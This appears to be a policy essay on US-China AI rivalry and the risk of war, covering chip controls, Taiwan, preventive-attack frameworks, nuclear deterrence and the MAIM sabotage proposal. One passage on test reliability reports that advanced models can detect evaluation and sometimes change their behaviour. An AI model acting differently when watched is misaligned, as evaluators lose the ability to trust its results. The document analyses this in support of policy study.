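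Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's chip purchases support that conclusion. A government that expected AGI within a few years and thought it would decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to buy every H200 it could get. Beijing has instead accepted less computing power now to build its own chip industry. But that choice is also consistent with a slower race, in which Beijing expects the decisive stage to come after it no longer needs American chips.

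### Whether this is an arms race

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition was not an arms race and looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, and military spending on it was growing from a low base. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, less than 1 per cent of its budget. Scharre worried that the competition would lead armed forces to use systems they had not tested properly.

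*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) accepts that "arms race" may be the wrong label, but argues that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry and that the competition in AI is taking place within one. The statistical evidence for the first claim comes from Rider and colleagues' study of military build-ups. If Scharre is right that AI is not a military build-up, that evidence does not directly apply to AI.

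Military budgets have grown since Scharre wrote. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, but that was still slightly more than 1 per cent of its budget. The AI competition is therefore not an arms race by the measures in the statistical studies. But military budgets leave out most of the relevant activity, because private companies build the largest data centres and armed forces can use the companies' models.

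The two countries are also building up conventional and nuclear forces. The Pentagon's count of Chinese nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. The United States has not expanded its stockpile in response, but if it did, the two countries would be in an arms race regardless of what happened in AI.

Whichever label is used, Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and each could enter a war expecting to win. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack could add to the misjudgment if one side did not know that its systems were already compromised. Epoch AI's work on Horinger suggests that outsiders can count the hardware to within a factor of about four, but satellite images do not show what the models running on it can do.

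Some analysts fear that AI will help one side find the other's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, which would threaten the other's secure second strike. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that wrongly feared an AI-enabled disarming strike might still be quicker to shoot in a crisis.

### Taiwan and the older dispute

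The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the competition in AI. In 1949 the losing side in China's civil war retreated to the island. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but claims it as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves unclear whether American forces would fight to defend the island. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, and in 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after Chinese missile tests.

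TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, including nearly all of Nvidia's best AI chips. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off the supply of chips, which the American lead in AI most depends on.

Many people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield", a term the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. On this view, China will not attack because it would lose chips its factories need, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. China usually spends more on imported chips than on crude oil, and Taiwan is one of its largest suppliers. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by about 17 per cent in the first year, compared with about 7 per cent for the United States.

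China could not solve the problem by capturing the plants, whereas Japan could hope to pump oil from captured fields. The plants depend on engineers, foreign chemicals and constant servicing by Dutch, Japanese and American companies, and would be worth little without them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate.

The export controls may weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that Beijing has less to lose from destroying Taiwan's chip plants if China is cut off from their chips, and that destroying them becomes more tempting as AI becomes more important to American power.

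A hypothetical example illustrates his argument. Suppose that without controls China would add 55 units of AI computing power a year, 50 of them from Taiwan. If a war destroyed the plants there, China would lose 50 units a year. Now suppose that controls cut China to 8 units a year, 3 of them from Taiwan, while the United States adds 100, 90 of them from Taiwan. In a war, China would lose 3 units a year and the United States would lose 90. The United States would go from adding about 12 times as much computing power as China to adding twice as much.

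This calculation exaggerates the benefit to China. Chips already in data centres would keep working after the plants were gone, so the United States would keep most of its lead for several years. The controls also cover only the most advanced AI chips and certain customers, and Chinese companies still buy many other chips from Taiwan. Losing AI chips would be a small part of the damage from a war that also stopped China's trade and might become nuclear. Thompson is probably right about the direction of the effect, but no public evidence suggests that it has been large enough to change Beijing's plans.

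The timing of Chinese military pressure on Taiwan suggests political motives. In August 2022, China held what were then its largest exercises around the island after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. This was two months before the first broad US chip controls. Later exercises mostly followed speeches by Taiwan's president or American arms sales.

The evidence that chips have prevented war is also weak. China did not invade during the decades before Taiwan made advanced chips, when China's navy was too weak to cross the strait against American opposition. That constraint is easing as its forces grow. American officials have said that Xi told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, although US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade in 2027. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, which will make the United States less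 vulnerable to losing Taiwan's factories but may give it less reason to fight for the island.

A crisis could start over Taiwan, and competition in AI raises the stakes for both sides. American leaders might take greater risks to protect Taiwan if they believed that losing it would also mean losing their lead in AI.

### Regional wars as a route to great-power war

A war between the United States and China could also grow out of a conflict that neither of them started. Kempkey and colleagues break this route down into four factors:

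P = R_war × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de).

Here R_war is the rate of regional wars, R_inv the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, R_esc the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and R_de the chance that they contain it. Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers on these factors. Suppose that four regional wars start each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, and a quarter of those create pressure to escalate. If governments contain 95 per cent of these cases, a great-power war happens about once a century. If they become slightly worse at managing crises and contain only 90 per cent, the risk doubles, to about one war every fifty years.

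Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken containment. Autonomous weapons could attack the wrong target, faster decisions could leave diplomats less time, and faked videos could make it harder for governments to trust what they see. But they think AI could also improve early warning and crisis management. They are more confident that the risk will increase than that it will increase by a lot.

The main evidence against them is the Cold War, when dozens of regional wars never led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was always high but the superpowers contained it. American warning systems, for instance, produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. This shows that the systems often needed checking, but not that many of the alarms came close to causing a war.

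The record is also less reassuring for the United States and China than for the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, though Kempkey and colleagues count that war as the closest case to a great-power war, not as an actual one. If China counts as a great power in 1950, a regional war has already led to fighting between great powers, the two that are now the main rivals in AI.

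They consider the South China Sea the most acute danger today. Chinese ships have repeatedly confronted Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef that both countries claim, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. They also argue that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. That is doubtful because in 1971 the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China leaned towards Pakistan.

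Regional wars also let armed forces test AI. According to Kempkey and colleagues, a Ukrainian system that scans drone footage identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They are almost certain that such wars speed up the spread of military AI, but much less certain that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on large armoured attacks in Ukraine, and a technology that favours defence could make war less likely.

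Data centres have already become targets. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the American-Israeli coalition, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed as a result. The attacks show that commercial data centres are hard to protect in a war, even in countries that are not the main combatants, though there is no sign that Iran was trying to slow the development of AI.

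### Current contacts between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration resumed talks on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described these as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

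Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China publicly called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

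The incident channel could help if an AI system caused damage across a border and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. But the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account describes how either country could check the other's compliance. The agreement Bessent described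 would still allow a person to approve a machine's recommendation within seconds.

Xinhua also reported that Xi had told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump had said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. American governments have used similar words for decades, but China has wanted them to say they oppose independence.

The friendlier relationship has not settled the dispute over technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, but also unresolved disagreements over AI chips and export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could test the truce. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

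A communication channel is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defense secretary then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused.

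## Would a state attack to stop or protect a lead in AI?

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has used force against the other's AI projects. Some analysts fear that if one country comes close to AGI, the other may choose to fight before it falls hopelessly behind.

### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to keep its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. The paper considers what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, without trying to settle whether AGI is coming.

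The framework has four variables. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quoted them from a later version of the paper. The table shows how each could raise or lower the pressure to attack.

| Variable | Attack is more tempting if | Attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI brings a large, sudden and lasting military advantage | AGI spreads slowly, so others have time to catch up |
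| Effectiveness of force | The rival depends on a few vulnerable data centres | The rival has many dispersed and hardened ones |
| Cost of force | The attacker expects the fighting to stay limited | The attacker expects a general war |
| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

A shift in power does not by itself give a state a reason to fight. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, partly because few British leaders expected an American attack. American and Chinese leaders trust each other much less than British and American leaders did then, and their dispute over Taiwan could lead to war.

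Force would probably not work against a large AI programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack could destroy the largest data centre, but developers could continue at other sites. A developer can copy a trained model to other computers, so an attacker would do best to strike before training ends. Israel had a similar reason to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started up.

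How much an attacker spends and risks depends heavily on the method. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and threats against researchers or investors. He points out that if a state would spend and risk almost nothing, it has little reason not to attack, even when the attack will probably fail. Covert sabotage could therefore be fairly likely even if war between the United States and China is very unlikely. Iran's nuclear programme faced about fifteen years of sabotage before Israel and the United States bombed it openly.

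### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war was low, but that a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

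A state without AGI would have to base the decision to attack on a forecast. It might not know how close its rival was, or whether AGI would matter as much as people said. A state that already had AGI would know more about what the technology could do. It might also be able to use AGI to find targets, break into computer networks and defend itself against retaliation, which would make an attack more effective and reduce the harm the state suffered in return.

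A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let q be the chance that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) if nobody attacks it. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and e the chance that it would lead to a general nuclear war. Suppose that leaders consider domination and nuclear war equally bad and ignore all other costs. If they do not attack, the chance of disaster is q. If they attack, it is e + (1 − e)(1 − s)q. Attacking is therefore the smaller risk if

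q > e/(e + s − es).

The percentages in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance that the attack works (s) | Chance of general war (e) | Attack is the smaller risk if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trailing state attacks the leader's main data centres | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| The leader has dispersed and hardened its data centres | 10% | 20% | 71% |
| A state with AGI attacks a rival that is close to it | 80% | 5% | 6% |

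With these numbers, the trailing state should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is nearly 50% or higher, while the state with AGI should attack even if it thinks the danger is fairly small.

But the state with AGI also has less to fear from waiting. If it loses its monopoly, it faces a rival with similar technology, whereas a state that fails to prevent a monopoly may face a rival that nobody can resist. So q should usually be lower for the monopolist. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, although several generals wanted to. The ranking by Burdette and Demelash is plausible, but it depends on whether AGI would make war much safer for the country that had it.

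### What leaders believe about AGI

Leaders would have to act before they knew these probabilities. Mueller therefore argued that their beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is approaching or what it will do. In his account, leaders go to war over AI only if competition gives them a motive to use force and they then decide that force is worth the risks. Even badly frightened leaders may decide against attacking.

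He also warned against assuming that China would want to stop an American project. Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then copy its work and use the technology more effectively. In that case, they would want to steal American research rather than destroy American laboratories. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

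IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Chinese leaders could therefore have accurate information about an American project and still not feel threatened by it.

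Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a dilemma for people who advise governments. They want leaders to understand how powerful AI may become, but RAND's analysis implies that leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Keeping this information from leaders could also be dangerous, because they would have little time to think if they learned it suddenly.

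Advisers can at least avoid exaggerating the military advantage AGI would bring. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a major war easily, because the other side adapts. It concludes that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people expect. If policymakers accepted this, they would have less reason to race, to keep their work secret or to attack.

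### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state may attack, rejects the assumption behind the most extreme fears about AGI, which is that its owner could escape nuclear retaliation. His main example, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the US population and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion, however large its enemies' economies and armies are. By the same reasoning, a country that became vastly richer through AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

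Fearon compared a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thought both very unlikely.

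An attacker would first have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, aircraft and buried warhead at about the same time. The defender could make this much harder with decoys. Fearon relied partly on work by Edward Geist, who argued that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

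The defender can also make some of its choices at random. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, even a superintelligent system cannot work out the choice before the general gives the order, because it lacks the necessary information. The defender could choose a mobile launcher's next location in the same way.

A first strike would also have to work on the first try, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as the Pentagon thinks China has, and an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, which leaves about a 45 per cent chance that at least one survives. Fearon doubted that AGI could even reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of untested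 steps.

Missile defence has the same problem, and the other side can also bypass the defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon pointed out that smugglers already bring in huge amounts of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

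A cyberattack on the enemy's command system is harder to dismiss, because one intrusion might disable hundreds of weapons at once and the calculation above would no longer apply. Fearon replied that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. He also expected any disruption of communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But he had no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system.

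Fearon thought an early lead in AGI could help a state take territory that its opponent did not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He was more worried that AGI would help terrorists make biological weapons. He also thought governments might respond to small improvements in first-strike technology with a costly and dangerous arms race. He considered a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, and saw more danger in a crisis in which each side feared the other was about to attack.

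### Replies to Fearon

Before Fearon's chapter appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a more alarming conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. Their premise that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence came from people who want the United States to race to build it. They did not argue for the premise themselves, but asked what else would follow from it.

If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, and other governments understood this, then China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe they could still win. The first contradicts the assumption that governments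 are well informed. The project is probably too large to keep secret, and if the race is close enough for rivals to hope to win, the United States cannot be sure of victory.

A nuclear-armed United States could retaliate, but an attacker might hope to keep the war limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons, and would need to do only enough damage to end the American lead. Katzke and Futerman thought a state might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Their argument is strongest against American advocates of a race who expect the United States to gain total dominance and China to accept it quietly. If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to race or to attack.

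Rendall and colleagues took a position between the two. They gave reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also found it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power to stop work that looked harmless. But they thought leaders might still take the risk, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if the alternative was letting a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were obviously improving themselves rapidly.

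They also questioned whether people can predict what superintelligence could do. They suggested that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this objection and compared such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no policy offers protection, and a government could not safely trust even itself with the technology.

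Fearon has the better argument about AI in the near future. A state would still have to build the sensors, missiles and interceptors for a disarming strike, and its rival could respond in the meantime. His argument is weaker if progress is so fast or so secret that the rival does not notice in time. It also does not rule out a war that starts because a government wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail.

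### Whether fast or slow progress is more dangerous

In her chapter of the same volume, Sarah Kreps argued that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments know that something powerful may be coming, but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compared it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty.

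Faster progress would shorten this period. Kreps also hoped that AGI itself would make crises safer by helping leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She recognised that such systems could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much. Her argument depends on rivals being able to roughly track each other's progress, for example from published test results and the size of data centres. She expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years.

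Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless governments or companies made a serious effort to prevent it. He thought speed itself was dangerous, because companies and governments that fear losing will neglect safety. In 2025 AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

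Brundage described two ways AI could lead to war. In a "flash war", automated military systems would respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting began before people understood what was happening. Or a state might attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Brundage called this preemptive war, but the motive is preventive if the rival is not about to strike. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, while AI could change the military situation within months.

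His evidence for corner-cutting comes mostly from commercial products, and he accepted that companies may have shortened their tests partly because they had become better at testing. Armed forces may also be more cautious than companies, since they buy technology slowly and usually want people to stay in control. He expected competition to make them less cautious.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle.

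Brundage's concern about speed becomes more serious if that cycle continues. If progress became twice as fast, a competitor six months behind would trail by as much progress as a year used to bring. Such a sudden shift would make a bargain harder to reach, although a company's technical lead is a poor measure of a country's military power.

Competition also creates a problem for Kreps's remedy, because it gives companies and governments a reason to hide what they have achieved. She acknowledged that a state hoping for a temporary advantage might refuse to be open. Test results are also becoming less reliable, because the most advanced models, as Rendall and colleagues noted, can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

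Kreps may still be right that hidden progress is more dangerous than visible progress, because a government that could not tell how far its rival had got might assume the worst. Chinese intelligence may know more than the public does. That knowledge could reduce the uncertainty, but it could also alarm Beijing if it showed that the American lead was widening. Kreps's argument therefore supports openness more than speed, since governments in a fast, hidden race would have less time to correct their mistakes.

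### What crisis games can show

Researchers also use games to study how people might behave in an AI crisis, as in RAND's series of Day After Artificial General Intelligence exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

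This fits Mueller's argument, because participants facing the same scenario gave different advice depending on what they believed about the technology. It also suggests that a long rivalry could turn into a crisis if officials think they have only days to respond to a breakthrough, because they may skip the reviews that would reveal weak intelligence or an unrealistic plan of attack. In 1963 and 1964, American officials had many months to study China's nuclear programme and found reasons not to attack it.

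Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act for governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), written by the game's organisers, reviews 43 games. It reports that races between players tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

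The share of games that end in war is not an estimate of the chance of a real war. Designers decide how powerful AGI is, how fast it arrives and what the players know. Experts dispute those assumptions, and repeating a game 43 times does not test them. Players may also take greater risks than real leaders because nobody dies if they are wrong, and Americans playing Chinese officials may act out American ideas about China.

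Mathematical games have a similar limitation, although their assumptions are easier to inspect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games. When the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to other actors, or systems with the wrong goals, conditions for cooperation against proliferation can emerge. Whether real governments would cooperate depends on whether they believe in those dangers and can check that their rivals are keeping an agreement.

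## Proposals to prevent attack: sabotage threats, restraint and resilience

Analysts who fear that a race to superintelligence could end in war disagree about how to prevent such a war. The best-known proposal would leave every country's AI projects open to sabotage, so that no government could expect to gain a monopoly. Its critics want to make AI projects harder to attack, or to have the leading country show that it would not use its lead to destroy others.

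### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, since the rival could use it to dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled system could threaten everyone. They therefore expect governments to disable such a project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, none should try for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

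Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM rests on a threat to sabotage a project before it is complete. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The paper calls this preemption, but the motive is preventive.

The proposal includes a ladder of responses, so that a government can start with mild ones and give its rival a chance to back down.

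| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

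Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. But then the developer would have received no warning, so covert sabotage may slow a project without deterring anyone.

MAIM also needs several conditions to remain stable. Each side has to understand the escalation ladder and know that the other is ready to use it. Governments should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They should also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections would help them tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was complying, which would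 protect its secrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, made the weaker claim that countries may soon enter such a standoff. This fits the evidence better. Governments can already spy on AI projects and could probably damage them, but there is no public sign that any government has slowed its AI work for fear of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that most people still regard training an AI model as legitimate and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do.

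### When to act, and on what evidence

AI progress has no obvious equivalent to a missile launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warned that a developer could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that governments could draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of developers making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year.

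Hendrycks and Khoja noted that most forecasts give such a process months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that this left too little margin for error. If research ran at ten times its present speed and a rival took three months to notice and agree on a response, the leader would gain two and a half years of progress. The line is also unclear, because AI systems already do part of the research and their share can grow gradually.

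Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example shows that a vague threat can deter, but only when the forbidden act is easy to detect. The United States would know at once if its grid failed, but it would need spies to learn about a secret Chinese research programme.

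Even good spies might not be able to judge how dangerous a rival's AI is, because developers themselves cannot reliably predict how well their next model will find software flaws, and they can greatly improve a model after its main training. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to MAIM mainly because a rival's progress is hard to observe. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks.

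A government that attacked after every intelligence alarm could find itself usually attacking harmless projects. Suppose that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting a dangerous project in any year. Intelligence agencies would detect such a project 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Only about 27 per cent of their alarms would then be correct.

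Hendrycks and Khoja answered that poor intelligence is a problem in any race to superintelligence and that the inspections they recommend would reduce it. Abecassis found this circular, because a government would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would be frightened and poorly informed in any such race. But under MAIM, governments would also have to be ready to act on what they think they know, which makes their errors more dangerous.

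### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Abecassis doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a determined rival. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. He noted that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the crisis games he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing.

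A modest chance of failure is unlikely to deter a government that expects an enormous gain. If success were worth ten times what the government would lose to sabotage, it would gain on average by going ahead unless the sabotage had more than a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. Rehman and colleagues added that a government gains little by stopping voluntarily, because it loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged.

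Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a project. A developer might choose safer methods to avoid sabotage, or spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These effects could slow a race, but the original claim was much stronger, that no government would dare try for a monopoly.

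The number of targets is another obstacle to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney warned that developers might learn to train models across many smaller sites. Hendrycks and colleagues countered that the most advanced projects still need huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that, for now, an attacker could do serious damage by hitting a few large sites. Whether that would stop a project depends on how many other chips its owner could use.

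The most serious objection concerns nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But their own example of the power grid suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation can deter cyberattacks, and the same fear would protect American data centres. The mildest steps on the ladder are therefore believable but would probably only slow a project, while few governments would dare to use the harshest steps, which might stop it, against a nuclear power.

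Abecassis proposed drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that gather large numbers of them. Outsiders can observe these more easily than research, and a government would have years to respond. But countries would have to delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Why rivals might choose sabotage

In Root's first game between the United States and China, a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose sabotage because each does better that way whatever the other does. Cooperation would leave both better off and bring the most economic growth.

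The table illustrates the idea with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A strike is a larger attack that also destroys most of the other side's ability to hit back.

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A | B strikes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A sabotages B** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes B** | 6, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

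Suppose first that strikes are impossible. If B leaves A alone, A gets 5 by sabotaging B and 4 by leaving it alone. If B sabotages A, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so they sabotage each other and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

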